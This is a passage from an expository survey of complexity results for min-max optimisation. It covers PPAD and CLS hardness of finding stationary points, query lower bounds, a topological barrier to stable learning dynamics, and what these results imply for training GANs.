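NP-hardness is poorly suited to describing the running time here, because it usually reflects the difficulty of deciding whether a solution exists, and one always does. Complexity theorists instead use the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its model problem, End-of-a-Line, concerns a network with 2ⁿ nodes, far too many to list. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. A short program computes any node's neighbours. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find another node where a line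 starts or ends. There must be one, because the given line has to stop somewhere. The convergence proof of STON'R uses the same argument. However, following the line to its end may take about 2ⁿ steps.

A problem is in PPAD if we can efficiently translate it into End-of-a-Line. It is PPAD-hard if we can efficiently translate every problem in PPAD into it, and PPAD-complete if both are true. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, is PPAD-complete. If any PPAD-complete problem had an efficient algorithm, we could solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, and PPAD would equal P, the class of efficiently solvable problems. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal.

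Minimisation is easier because f itself measures progress. Each gradient step lowers f by at least a fixed amount until the slope is small, so if f is bounded, this takes at most about 1/ε² steps. The problem becomes hard only if we want a running time polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of digits of accuracy. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that the problem is then complete for CLS, the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of problems where a search can improve some score at every step.

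In general, games have no such score. Suppose the game (x − y)² starts at (0, 0). The max-player moves to y = 1, the min-player follows to x = 1, the max-player goes back to y = 0, and the min-player returns to x = 0. Every move improves the mover's payoff by 1, but the players end where they started. Daskalakis and colleagues see this as the key difference from minimisation. The payoff at a point need not depend on how many moves led there, so a game can contain a very long path that an algorithm cannot recognise from nearby values.

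### When one player's choice restricts the other's

Daskalakis and colleagues proved the first hardness result for games where the pair (x, y) must lie in a given polytope, so that moving x can change which y are allowed. Finding a stationary point in these games is PPAD-complete, even if 1/ε, L and the bound on the slopes grow only polynomially with the number of variables. They also proved that finding one can take exponentially many queries. Their proof turns a grid version of Brouwer's fixed-point problem into a smooth payoff and uses the constraints to keep x and y close together.

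Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, found a much simpler proof that shows why this link matters. Their payoff is

f(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀF(x),

where F assigns a direction to each point. If the constraints keep x close to y, the min-player's slope is approximately F(x), and the max-player's is exactly −F(x). The min-player moves against its slope and the max-player moves along its own, so both move in the direction −F(x). They can come to rest only where F is zero or where −F pushes them against the edge of the domain. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard even if F(x) = Dx + c for a fixed matrix D and vector c, a problem called LinVI.

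The payoff is then quadratic in x and linear in y, and the problem is hard even for a constant ε. The hardness comes from the constraints that link x and y. If the constraints did not link them, the methods of the previous section would find a stationary point in polynomial time, because the payoff is concave in y.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial result without such a link. It studies games where swapping the players' choices reverses the sign of the payoff, so that f(x, y) = −f(y, x). Finding a stationary point with x = y is PPAD-complete in these games, even for quadratic payoffs. If both players start at the same point, GDA with equal steps keeps x = y, so GDA started this way cannot reach a stationary point in polynomial time in every such game unless PPAD = P. A stationary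 point where x and y clearly differ need not exist, and finding one is NP-hard. The paper leaves open how hard it is to find a stationary point when either kind will do.

### Independent constraints

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the case where neither player's choices restrict the other's. Each player picks d numbers between 0 and 1, and 1/ε, L and the bounds on f and its slopes are polynomial in d. Finding a stationary point is still PPAD-hard, so no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless PPAD = P.

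Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove hardness by using the distance between the players' variables to store information. Many earlier hardness proofs for equilibria instead made one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by getting closer, the other gains by moving away. Their proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit whose wires can form loops, where each wire must be labeled 0, 1 or "undefined" so that every gate's rule holds. For each wire, both players control a block of variables. The wire counts as 1 if the two blocks are far apart and as 0 if they are close.

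- If the gate before a wire outputs 0, the payoff gives both players a reason to bring their blocks together.
- If the gate outputs 1, the payoff switches on a LinVI problem, which drives the blocks apart unless one of them contains a solution to it.

The exception for LinVI solutions is unavoidable because, by Brouwer's theorem, any payoff term that is zero whenever the blocks coincide has a stationary point where they coincide. The proof therefore makes such points hard to find. Every stationary point of the whole game gives either a valid labelling of the circuit or a solution to LinVI, and both problems are PPAD-hard.

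Each wire also feeds later gates, which disturbs the slopes of its own variables by an unknown amount. To counter this, Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each block many copies of its variables and add a different correction to each copy. The range of corrections grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the disturbance grows at most logarithmically, so with enough copies some of the corrections nearly cancel the disturbance.

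In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that, on the same domain and with ε again inversely polynomial in d, finding a stationary point can require at least 2^(dᶜ) queries for some fixed c > 0. This bound holds whether or not PPAD = P, even if the algorithm has unlimited time between queries and each query also returns all derivatives up to any fixed order. It therefore applies to second-order methods such as STON'R, which always reaches a stationary point but must sometimes take exponentially long.

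The February proof could not give this bound, because an algorithm that sees the whole circuit can solve it without queries. The new proof adds a gate whose output the algorithm can learn only by querying, and replaces LinVI with a smooth map whose fixed points take exponentially many queries to find. It leaves open whether the number of queries could be polynomial in d for each fixed ε, for instance about d^(1/ε).

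### Quadratic payoffs on a box

The payoffs in these proofs are complicated, but the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic payoffs when ε is inversely polynomial in the number of variables. Two groups showed this independently in June 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a hypercube, even if the payoff has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. The other proof is in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026).

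Quadratic games without constraints are easy, because the stationary points solve a system of linear equations and a matrix test shows which of them are local minimax. On a box, each variable may also be at its lower or upper bound, and we do not know in advance which ones are. If we guess which variables are at which bounds, the problem is linear again, but with ten variables per player there are 3²⁰ possible guesses, or about 3.5 billion. Unless PPAD = P, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a stationary point in every quadratic game on a box.

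Both groups first construct a hard payoff of degree three and then replace its cubic terms with quadratic ones. The replacement can only be approximate, because a quadratic game with rational coefficients always has a rational stationary point, while some cubic games have only irrational ones.

Anagnostides and colleagues first write each cubic term as a combination of cubes. For x between 0 and 1, x³ lies on or above all its tangents, and the highest tangent at any point approximates it well. They add variables that let a player choose among the tangents at grid points. Each tangent is linear in x, so multiplying it by a choice variable gives a quadratic term. With grid points 0.1 apart, for example, the highest tangent at x = 0.52 is the one drawn at 0.5, which has slope 0.75, compared with 0.81 for x³. A finer grid reduces the error, and matching the slopes is enough because stationarity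 depends only on them.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two play against each other and teammates share a payoff but choose their strategies independently. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.

### One number for each player

The hardness proofs so far need many variables. If each player chooses a single number between 0 and 1, we can find an approximately stationary point by checking a grid of about 1/ε² points. It is harder to determine whether the time can be polynomial in log(1/ε). When one player minimises a function of one number, bisection achieves this by halving the search interval at every step.

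In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is CLS-hard even when each of the two players controls only one number. It therefore has no efficient algorithm unless every problem in CLS has one. They also proved that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so each additional digit of accuracy roughly triples the lower bound.

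The proof starts from a version of End-of-a-Line in which every node has a score that increases along its line. It represents the lines as paths in the square and uses a payoff for which GDA can stop moving only near line ends that count as solutions. The problem is also in PPAD, so its exact difficulty lies between CLS and PPAD.

### What follows for the two local concepts

In their May 2026 paper, Bernasconi and colleagues argue that their lower bound is stronger because it concerns stationarity, which both local concepts require. This is right for games that have a local saddle point or a local minimax point, because anyone who finds one has also found a stationary point. But many games have neither. For example, the game y² − 2xy, with both players between −1 and 1, has stationary points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but none of them is a local saddle point or a local minimax point.

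These theorems would show that local minimax points are hard to find where they exist only if we also knew that the hard games contain them. Suppose an algorithm returns a local minimax point if there is one and otherwise correctly reports that there is none. It would not contradict the theorems, because its report in a game without one would not help us find a stationary point. The same is true of local saddle points.

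The theorems show that finding the stationary points and then testing each one with derivatives is not an efficient general method, because even finding the first point may take exponentially long.

A different kind of solution, the greedy adversarial equilibrium, can be easier to find. Mangoubi and Vishnoi's algorithm finds one with polynomially many evaluations. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because Mangoubi and Vishnoi's games have no constraints and their condition on the min-player concerns an averaged greedy maximum instead of the slope of f.

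### A topological barrier to stable learning

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026) proves a limit on stability that holds regardless of computing power. It considers continuous, deterministic learning rules that leave every stationary point where it is. Projected GDA, extragradient and momentum methods can all take this form. If the set of stationary points has a hole, as a loop does, no such rule can both make the whole set stable and attract every starting point to it.

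The idea is easiest to see for a loop. A box has no holes, so we can gradually shrink the loop to a point inside it. If we apply the learning rule many times to every stage of this shrinking, the original loop stays in place and the later stages all end up close to the stationary set. The loop would then shrink to a point while staying inside a thin tube around the original loop, which is impossible.

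The main example is a quadratic game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Its stationary points form a loop of six edges and one isolated point, and the barrier remains under small changes to the payoff. In this example, the isolated point alone rules out such a rule. The box of possible choices is connected, and a continuous rule keeps it connected, so the rule cannot move the box close to two separate sets while leaving both in place. The loop matters more in games whose stationary points form a single connected set.

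The barrier is also less restrictive than it sounds, because ordinary minimisation fails the same requirement. Gradient descent on (x² − 1)² with small steps converges to −1, 0 or 1 from every start between −2 and 2. But these three points are not a stable set, because a small disturbance at 0 sends the player to −1 or 1. A method can therefore reach a stationary point from every start even if the set of all stationary points is unstable. The result excludes convergence proofs based on a continuous measure of progress that is zero exactly at the stationary points and falls at every step elsewhere. It does not apply to random or discontinuous rules, or to methods such as CESP that are designed to leave some stationary points.

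### What follows for neural networks

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's hardness result concerns the hardest games of a given size, and the payoffs in its proof encode circuits designed to be difficult. It therefore does not establish why GANs and adversarial training are difficult in practice, although they present it as a fundamental reason. Nobody has shown that the payoffs of trained networks resemble those in the proof. In experiments by Berard and colleagues, ordinary gradient methods brought GANs close to stationary points, which suggests that those games were not among the hard ones.

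The size of the hard games is another reason for caution. With the constants in the May 2026 proof, even the smallest hard game has more than 10⁶⁴ variables per player. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants small, so much smaller hard games may exist, but the theorem gives no useful bound for a network of realistic size. The required accuracy also increases with the number of variables, but people often stop training at moderate accuracy.

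These results mainly limit what researchers can prove. No method that relies on payoffs and derivatives can find a stationary point in polynomially many steps in every smooth game on a box. A fast guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption about the game, such as concavity in y, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition or the Minty condition, and its practical value depends on whether real networks satisfy that assumption. If training fails to settle in a particular game, a better optimiser may still help.
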